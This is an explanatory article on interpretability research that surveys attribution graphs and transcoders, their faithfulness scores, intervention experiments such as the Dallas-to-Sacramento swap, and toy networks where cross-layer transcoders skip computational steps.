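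Researchers do the last stage by hand. They read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group similar features into "supernodes", which are the boxes in the published diagrams. Labels can be wrong even for simple features. In a study of addition, the team first labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5. Only after plotting its activity over all two-digit sums did they notice that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

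The diagrams also leave out features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues therefore do not measure whether the parts shown are sufficient to produce the answer. The scores they report are for the larger graphs from which the diagrams come.

### How much of the graph is error

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of interpretable features. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

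Suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from one feature and 20% from an error node, while 75% of the influence on that feature comes from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher because it still counts the other steps in a path that ends in an error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.78.

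In Ameisen and colleagues' example for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. These scores were measured before pruning, which lowers them. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the default pruning left a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

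The surrogate that always outputs 0 would do badly on these scores, since its graph would contain only errors, but a transcoder that predicts each layer's output accurately by the wrong steps could still do well. The scores can also fall as the replacement model's outputs get closer to the original's. In a joint review by several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the two models' predictions closer together. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

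### Comparing predicted and measured effects

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of intervening on the original network. To intervene on a feature, they calculated how the MLP outputs would change if the feature had a different activation, wrote the changed outputs into a range of layers, and let the network run normally after that range. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

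Some of the predictions are almost guaranteed to hold. Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, and a researcher suppresses A. B's activation depends on the product of its encoder vector and the residual stream, and suppressing A removes A's decoder vectors from that stream. The weight of the edge from A to B was computed from these same vectors, so B is nearly certain to fall as predicted, whether or not the network itself contains that step. But the effect must pass through the network's own MLPs to reach C and the output, so the predictions for those can fail. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

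To measure how well the graphs predict effects between features, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the influence the graph assigned to each feature on a later feature with the measured change in that later feature. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the team compared only the sizes of the changes, not their directions. The comparison also probably included many direct effects that the graphs predict correctly automatically, so 0.72 is a generous estimate of how well they predict the network's own steps.

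A more general test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original network, and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the relative size of the changes, so the surrogate got the size about right and most of its error was in the direction.

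Over the following layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its size became badly wrong, perhaps because the local model cannot adjust its rescaling. Larger transcoders did not help. They reconstructed activations better, but the direction of their responses was slightly less faithful, so better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a better match in mechanism.

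These results support short chains of effects more than long ones. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. When they test a diagram, they usually change a group of features at once. They often set the activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, because setting them to 0 has too little effect. They also usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. A positive result therefore shows that the features can affect the output as expected, but not how much they normally contribute to it.

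### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

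The graph contains both a route through Texas and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the first, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". In the second, Dallas features have direct positive connections to Austin features.

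To check the graph against Haiku, the team suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the team suppressed "say a capital" itself, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals. The state and the request for a capital therefore affect the answer through largely separate paths.

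The most informative test was a swap:

1. Run Haiku on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph has the same shape, with California features where the Texas features were.
2. Return to the Dallas prompt, suppress the Texas features and activate the California features.
3. Let Haiku complete the sentence. It answers "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The prompt still mentions Dallas and never mentions California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento", so later parts of Haiku must be able to take a state from these features and supply its capital. The team found the California features on a different prompt, so the result also shows that the two prompts share this step. Together with the suppression tests, this result is good evidence that an intermediate representation of the state helps produce the answer to the Dallas prompt.

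The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from this route and how much from the direct one. Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to activate the new features, and a strong enough activation could outweigh a direct route that matters a great deal when nobody intervenes. The swap also doesn't show that these features are the only place where Haiku represents the state. When the team inserted features for places that were not US states, they sometimes needed larger values to change the answer, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

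The result also does not establish that Haiku reasons in two steps about other cities, or about other questions with the same structure, such as the nationality of a book's author. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models used two-step recall on some prompts but not on others. They describe their cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. To support a general claim, someone would need to make the same swap on many pairs of prompts, chosen in advance, and report how often the answer changed as predicted. This rate would be close to the interchange-intervention accuracy described earlier.

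*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* automates the grouping and labelling of nodes and runs the procedure on a set of questions about capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) starts from the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B and has a language model write four or five variants that keep the sentence structure but change the places and other content. These variants help show whether a feature plays the same role in prompts other than the one where it was found.

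### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues describe the fixed attention patterns as one of the method's most important limits. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", which explains very little. An induction head would find "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The graph leaves out that step, though older methods based on attention heads can find it.

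The gap is more serious when attention does the difficult part of the task. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature was active on the token after "(B", but not how Haiku had identified 1945 as the correct year.

Error nodes can also block the analysis. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refuses a request for password-stealing software. The request used scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The CLT's training data contained little text of this kind. Researchers studying how models respond to unusual attacks would probably run into this problem often.

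The graphs normally contain only active features, so they do not show what would have happened if a feature had not been suppressed. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher would have to know that these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", but they have no general way to pick out the important inactive features from tens of millions.

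Each graph also covers only one prompt. The joint review compares graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph for 57 + 39 can show how the model added those two numbers, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Features may also split a simple structure into many pieces. Other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show many separate "lookup" features, each for certain combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two descriptions as broadly compatible, but a reader would not have guessed the helix from the graphs alone.

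Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their diagrams capture only a small part of what the model does. We cannot infer from these cases how often Haiku uses understandable steps, because prompts on which it does are probably easier to explain.

The team defends the method by arguing that a graph provides a hypothesis, which experiments on the original model then test. Mechanisms are often hard to guess in advance, and a graph can suggest one within an hour or two. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to choose which cases to study before running those experiments. If they kept to this order, they selected cases because the graphs were interesting, not because the interventions succeeded.

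This is a good defence of claims that an experiment on Haiku has tested, such as the role of the Texas features. It does not cover the other edges in the same graph, or claims that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

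*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) draws a wider conclusion from one of the same cases, a prompt about a pregnant patient whose symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. It argues from the graph that Haiku took a route resembling understanding instead of a superficial one. An experiment supports part of this argument by showing a link between the diagnosis and the choice of question. When researchers intervened on the preeclampsia features, Haiku's leading suggestion was to ask about decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that the graph is only approximate. Whether the link amounts to understanding also depends on a philosophical definition of understanding, which no intervention can test.

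### Planning in larger and smaller models

One of the best-known claims in the Haiku study is that Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

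Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to test how far this extends to five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Showing that a probe can predict the future word from the activations isn't enough.

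In a simple test, models have to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had written the article. Setting such features to 0 made the models less likely to choose "an", and multiplying them by five made models that had failed much more likely to choose correctly. Multiplying random features did not help. Setting the features to 0 or multiplying them by five had little effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

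The team also tested a simpler explanation, in which the accountant features raise the logit of "an" directly, without acting through other features. They boosted the accountant features again while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. So the effect passes through other features, as the graph suggests. This experiment tests a chain of effects in the original model, and its result was not guaranteed in advance.

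The same models showed little sign of planning whole lines of poetry. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the models did not choose the preceding words to lead up to the new rhyme. With the new rhyme features active, they were as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording as after the wording they had generated following the change. The Haiku result does not carry over to these models, although they are also transformers and often rhyme correctly.

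### Graphs for image generators

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. They trained transcoders for its MLPs and built a local replacement model with the same kinds of correction, including stored error terms and fixed attention. These corrections are again designed to leave the output unchanged on the chosen input. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one layer, position and step, not the whole image. The graphs also exclude most of the later layers.

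Mazur and colleagues built about 150 attribution graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. For ten experiments, they showed annotators pairs of pictures, one with an intervention and one without, and did not say which was which. They also compared features chosen from a graph with features chosen in other ways.

In one experiment, researchers tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tend to be active together with the target. The successful interventions show that the chosen features affect the picture. The comparisons show that the graph helped to find better features, which is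 evidence that its edges contain information about the original model.

### Neurons compared with transcoder features

Researchers can also build the graphs from the network's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues used only the most active neurons as features and got worse results than with transcoders on every measure they tried. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

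They also keep only the most active neurons, but treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. Without further training, these neurons reproduced the original model's predictions poorly. After the researchers trained one more matrix to correct the output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction without making the surrogate's predictions more like the original model's.

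Many transcoder features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for 12 of the 13 transcoders they studied. They were much less common in early layers.

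Neuron features are also more stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of a Gemma model, changing only the random starting point, and looked for features that appeared in both:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
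| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features appeared in both runs at each transcoder size. Of the other features, about 9% appeared in both runs for the smallest transcoder and only about 1% for the largest. Two teams using the same method could therefore draw graphs of the same prompt with mostly different features, as happened with circuits in GPT-2. Some of these differences may be harmless if several features in one transcoder together serve the same function as a few in the other.

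Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in their input. In the earlier example, x² and 2x + 3 both equal 9 when x is 3, but a small increase in x raises x² by about six times that amount and 2x + 3 by only twice that amount. A Jacobian is a table of these rates, one for each pair of input and output. A transcoder for the Gemma model scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means its Jacobian has the same pattern as the MLP's. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05, so most of the match to the MLP's small responses came from features that copy neurons.

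A test on addition also favoured neurons. Other researchers had identified 28 neurons important for addition in one layer of a Llama model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other transcoder features that seemed involved in addition had no strong effect.

Transcoders are still useful. In a search for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. In a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each respond to several things, and the transcoder combined neurons into features that respond only to red. Attribution graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than those built from one of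 the two transcoder families tested, though not the other. The Jacobian measures only very small changes, so it does not show how a transcoder would respond to an intervention as large as the Dallas swap.

Most of these results concern per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary study of two small cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature contributes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original computation. This evidence is indirect, since a feature could correctly describe the combined effect of many neurons without resembling any one of them. To settle the question, researchers need networks whose computational steps they already know.

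## Transcoders that reach the right output by a different route

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently from the MLP. To check for this directly, researchers need a network whose steps they already know. In two small networks of this kind, the sparsity penalty led transcoders to the wrong steps even though they predicted the output well. The evidence from large language models is less direct because nobody has an independent record of the steps those models compute.

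### A feature for a single data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a network that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. It uses two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. Each output depends on only one input. Olah trained transcoders to predict the network's outputs from its inputs, using a tanh sparsity penalty like the one used for cross-layer transcoders. In the training data, each input was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned features almost identical to the network's own.

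Olah then repeated one particular input many times in the training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Training determines λ and b. If they were 1 and 2, for example, the feature would have a value of 1 when the input is p, and would add exactly the right output. It would stay off if one of the first three numbers was 1 and all the others were 0. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not.

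The sparsity penalty encourages this memorisation. The network's own method needs three active features on p, one for each 1 in the list, while the datapoint feature can produce the output alone. Using the datapoint feature therefore reduces the penalty every time p appears. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

To get the saving, the transcoder also has to keep its three ordinary features off when the input is p. In Olah's experiment, these features changed direction so that they no longer responded to p, but this kind of change can cause errors on other inputs. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) is 0 on p, and it is correctly 1 when x₁ is 1 and the other numbers are 0. But when x₂ is −1 and the other numbers are 0, it is 0.6, while the correct first output is 0. The transcoder would need another feature to cancel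 this error.

Language models memorise some text that appears often in their training data, and in those cases a datapoint feature accurately describes what the model does. A researcher who finds such a feature in a transcoder cannot tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Matching responses as well as outputs

The transcoder and the network give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes in the input, so their Jacobians differ. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises only the first output of the network, while the transcoder's datapoint feature, with λ = 1, raises the first three outputs together.

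Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing this in full would be very expensive for a large layer. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results:

average over v of K × ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

K is a constant. In effect, this nudges the input in a random direction and checks whether the transcoder and the MLP respond the same way. In the absolute-value problem, it removed the datapoint feature, but some ordinary features were still slightly rotated.

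A transcoder could satisfy this test without learning the right steps. For example, when x is 1, the feature ReLU(100x − 99.9) with an output weight of 0.01 adds only 0.001 to the output, so the sparsity penalty is tiny, but it adds 1 to the slope. Olah saw transcoders use features of this kind, with large weights and very negative biases. The tanh penalty reduces the problem because it is closer to a count of active features than a penalty proportional to how strongly they activate.

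Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, the Jacobian will have one strong direction for the feature, and Olah expects it to have nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A good explanation should leave out the weak ones. Nobody has a rule for how much of the Jacobian is a side effect in a real model, so it is hard to say what score a faithful transcoder should get.

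Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a Gemma transcoder matches the full MLP's Jacobian and found a score of about 0.3. They also tested the MLP's own most active neurons, with no training. In late layers, these neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, but still scored far below perfect. Some of the transcoder's shortfall therefore comes from using only a few units at a time, and would remain even if every unit were correct.

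Comparing a transcoder with known units avoids this difficulty. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. They allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once, so each MLP's output was a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same size and sparsity as the MLP, which made an exact copy of the MLP possible.

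The transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but it did not recover the model's own neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. This average gives rarely active neurons as much weight as frequently active ones, so the neurons that contribute most to the output may match better.

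The same experiment also supports transcoders in one respect, because having to predict the MLP's output from its input brought the transcoder considerably closer to the model's units than a sparse autoencoder that only reconstructed the output. The autoencoder reached 0.465, with an error of 0.038. The transcoder's advantage held at other levels of sparsity and with two other training methods.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

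The error in Olah's transcoder is inside a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also get the order of the steps wrong, because its features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose weights were set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

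The first MLP has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second has one:

- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The last neuron, i, is on only if both pairs differ. For example, if a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1 while f and g are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If d changes to −1, h becomes 0 and so does i. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so it is easy to see which values a transcoder feature uses.

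The team trained a per-layer transcoder and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features in each layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. In the per-layer transcoder, the second-layer features used only e, f, g and h, as the network does. When the sparsity penalty was strong enough, the CLT had no active features in the second layer.

The CLT relied entirely on eight first-layer features. Four each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the pairs was equal. So the CLT had learned a lookup table from the inputs to everything the network computes later.

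A researcher who trusted the CLT would conclude that i is computed directly from the inputs and that e, f, g and h play no part in it. But in the network, removing the second-layer neuron or cutting the connection between the two MLPs breaks the computation. An attribution graph would not reveal this mistake. Since the reconstruction is perfect, all the error nodes would be zero and both graph scores from the previous section would be perfect.

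CLT features can write to several layers because several layers of a model may all add to the same feature, acting together like one large MLP. In that case, one CLT feature that writes to all of those layers is a better description than a separate feature for each. In the Boolean network, however, the second layer computes something new from the first layer's output. A CLT can represent both cases in the same way, so a reader cannot tell from its graph which one occurs in the model.

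### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. The penalty for each feature is the tanh of a number proportional to the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature has N decoder vectors of equal length, the concatenated vector is only √N times as long as one of them.

Suppose a feature with one decoder vector has a penalty of tanh(2), or 0.964. Adding a second decoder vector of the same length, which writes to the next layer, multiplies the 2 by √2 and raises the penalty to tanh(2.83), or 0.993, an increase of 0.029. Using a separate feature of the same strength to compute the next layer's output would instead add 0.964. Some CLTs keep a fixed number of features active instead of using this penalty, so extra decoders add no penalty in them.

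If real CLTs took this shortcut, they would do more of their computation in early layers. The team found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In CLT graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily over all the layers.

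Shabalin and Piotrowski's two small CLTs also relied heavily on writing to later layers. These writes generally made up more than 80% of the decoder's squared length for features unlike any neuron, compared with around 50% for neuron-like features in late layers.

None of these patterns proves that the CLTs skip steps. A CLT would also have more features in early layers if many of the model's features persisted from layer to layer, since it needs to introduce each one only once. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different developers, so some of the difference may come from how they were trained.

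### Inputs outside the lookup table

The Boolean CLT agreed with the network on all 16 inputs, but the network also accepts other numbers. If a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, then e is 3, the other first-layer neurons are 0, and i = 3 − 1 = 2. This is surprising for an AND, since c and d are equal. It happens because the last neuron only adds up the four values it receives in the second step, so one large value can make up for a missing one.

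A lookup table that gave the answer for the closest of the 16 listed inputs would return 0 here. The trained CLT is not exactly such a table, and its response would depend on its weights. A simple one-step surrogate shows how a model of this kind can drift away from the network. It adds up four features, one for each choice of signs:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

On the 16 binary inputs, this sum always equals i. With b = −1 and c = d = 1, it behaves like this as a increases:

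| a | Network | One-step surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |

The surrogate is right at a = 3 only by coincidence, so a single successful test on a new input would have been misleading. Enough tests would reveal errors in any finite one-step surrogate with ReLU or JumpReLU features. On a plot of a − b against c − d, the boundary where each of its features switches on is an infinite straight line, while the boundary for i is an octagon. No finite set of such lines can produce changes that stop at the octagon's corners.

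A reader of the work suggested testing the CLT on non-binary inputs in this way. Lange, one of the researchers, liked the idea but argued that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs on new inputs. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and no test of their outputs would reveal that they take different steps. The next section covers the dispute over whether this difference matters if every prediction is right.

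### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The same team looked for a similar disagreement in a language model. The MIT licence, a short legal text attached to much open-source software, gives users the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. The team wanted to know whether the model only recites the licence or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

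Using per-layer transcoders, the team found two important groups of features in late layers. One group promotes any form of the word "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they single out "sell". The team concluded that Gemma's general circuits remain active when it recites the licence, and that a few memorised features adjust the circuits' result.

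The CLT's graph also contained a feature for forms of "sell" and another that was active at every comma in the licence's list of verbs. But these were connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which identified individual tokens or were always active. The team found no counterpart to the present-tense verb features. A reader of this graph would conclude that Gemma had memorised the whole phrase and used no general grammar to complete it.

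To check that the verb features were not specific to the licence, the team had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of the prompts with verb lists and none of those without. Reversing the features at moderate strength made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell". On an invented licence, the same change made it favour words such as "publishing" and "printing".

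These results show that the features respond to something more general than the MIT licence, although they missed nearly half of the suitable prompts. The steering result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the team steered features in layer 22 and layer 25, the model's last layer. These features promote present-tense verbs, so reversing them lowers those verbs' scores almost directly. This would probably work whether or not Gemma normally uses a separate grammatical step to choose "sell".

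A more informative test would change Gemma's own activations, removing only what the late MLPs compute from the earlier verbs and leaving everything that identifies the licence in place. If Gemma then stopped favouring the present tense, the per-layer account would have much better support. If it still gave "sell" the same probability, the grammatical features would be active but unnecessary here, perhaps because the memorised route is enough.

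Comparing how well the two surrogates reproduce the model's outputs would not show whether either one computes them the way the model does. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers and got much worse when they replaced every layer at every position. The paper then uses CLTs because only they give explicit contributions from one layer to another. That is a practical advantage, but the Boolean CLT got its cross-layer contributions wrong even though its outputs were perfect.

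### Missing from the surrogate, present in the network

The CLT's account of the licence depends on the claim that no general grammatical circuit contributes to "sell". But a CLT can lack a feature that the model computes. Anyone who inspected only the Boolean CLT would find no feature that uses e, f, g or h to produce i, and could wrongly conclude that the network has no second step. The perfect reconstruction would make this conclusion look well supported.

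A sparse model can also miss a feature by splitting it. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, which may all point in directions other than the one the network uses. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, describes cases in which feature splitting kept sparse autoencoders from finding the direction that mattered for the computation.

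For these reasons, failing to find a feature in a transcoder is weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding computation. A search with a different kind of transcoder can show that the computation is present after all, as it may have done for the verb features, but a second failed search wouldn't prove it absent, since both kinds might miss the same thing. To prove that, researchers would have to block every route by which the computation could act in the network itself and show that the network's behaviour stays the same. In a large model, they seldom know all of those routes.

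A transcoder can also contain a feature that the network lacks, as with Olah's datapoint feature. So if one surrogate has a feature that another lacks, this does not prove that the second surrogate is wrong.

### How far the argument extends to language models

Training a transcoder to match every layer, with one nonlinear step per layer, gives some protection against wrong steps. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which would probably be using the same algorithm if their memory contents were identical after every operation.

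This is a good defence of per-layer transcoders, though the absolute-value example shows it is incomplete. It helps CLTs less. The Boolean CLT also matched the network's values after each layer, but it computed the second set from the original inputs instead of from the first set. It resembles a program that shows the right memory contents at every stage of sorting but computes each one from the original unsorted list.

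The shortcut may be impractical for larger problems. Suppose a network combined n XORs with AND. A lookup table with a feature for each true case would need 2ⁿ features (1,024 for ten XORs), while the two-step method needs 2n + 1 neurons (21 for ten XORs). The sparsity penalty would not discourage the table, because only one feature would be active at a time. But the dictionary would have to be large enough to hold all the features, and the training data would have to include every case often enough for the CLT to learn it.

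The Dallas graph is direct evidence that CLTs do not always skip steps. It came from a CLT and included Texas as an intermediate step, which the swap to California confirmed in Haiku itself. A lookup table would have needed separate entries for many cities. A shortcut is much easier to learn for text that appears word for word in millions of files, like the MIT licence.

The per-layer account of the licence could be wrong. The paper acknowledges that Gemma may store the phrase as a simple table, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step that the model does not use. Another of the team's findings counts slightly against the CLT. CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which the team had expected to be the easiest, and the team could not explain why. This makes a CLT's graph a poor basis for saying how the model recites such text.

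### Detecting and preventing skipped steps

The simplest check is to count the active features in each layer. A CLT with many active features in early layers and almost none in later ones may be skipping steps, especially if a layer with clearly active neurons has no active features. Researchers can compare these counts and the graphs with those of per-layer transcoders for the same model. The open Circuit Tracer library supports both types, according to Neuronpedia. Counts can also differ for reasons other than skipped steps, so this check is most useful for choosing where to look more closely.

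A more decisive test interferes with the connection between two layers:

1. Find a CLT feature that writes to both an earlier and a later layer.
2. In the original model, let the earlier layer run normally, but block the later layer from receiving what it added.
3. See whether the later layer still makes its usual contribution.

If the later layer still contributes when the earlier layer's result is blocked, both layers may be adding to the same feature independently, and the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) description could be right. If the contribution disappears, the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, and the CLT has left out a step. In the Boolean network, blocking e, f, g and h reduces i to 0. This test is harder to run in a language model, where the values to block do not have separate directions.

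Comparing Jacobians one layer at a time could detect the same problem. When both pairs of Boolean inputs differ, raising e by 0.1 as it enters the second MLP raises i by 0.1. The CLT's prediction for that layer would not change, because it uses only first-layer features, which are already fixed by then. Olah tested Jacobian matching on a transcoder for a single layer, so its effect on CLTs during training is still an open question.

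The paper with the Boolean example proposed several changes to training, which had not yet been tested. One is to limit each feature's output to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers. The Boolean shortcut covers only two layers, so this limit would not prevent it. Another proposal is to reward features whose activity follows that of the model's own neurons.

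The team considered it most promising to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. N equal decoders would then count N times as much as one, instead of √N times. Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also made the penalty harder to tune.

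The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the earlier example, a second decoder doubles the 2 inside the tanh under the new rule, so the penalty becomes tanh(4), or 0.999. The second decoder now adds 0.035 to the penalty instead of 0.029, which is still far less than the 0.964 a separate feature would add. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder separately and summing the results would add the full 0.964 for the second decoder. But it would also penalise features that really do persist across layers, which CLTs are meant to simplify.

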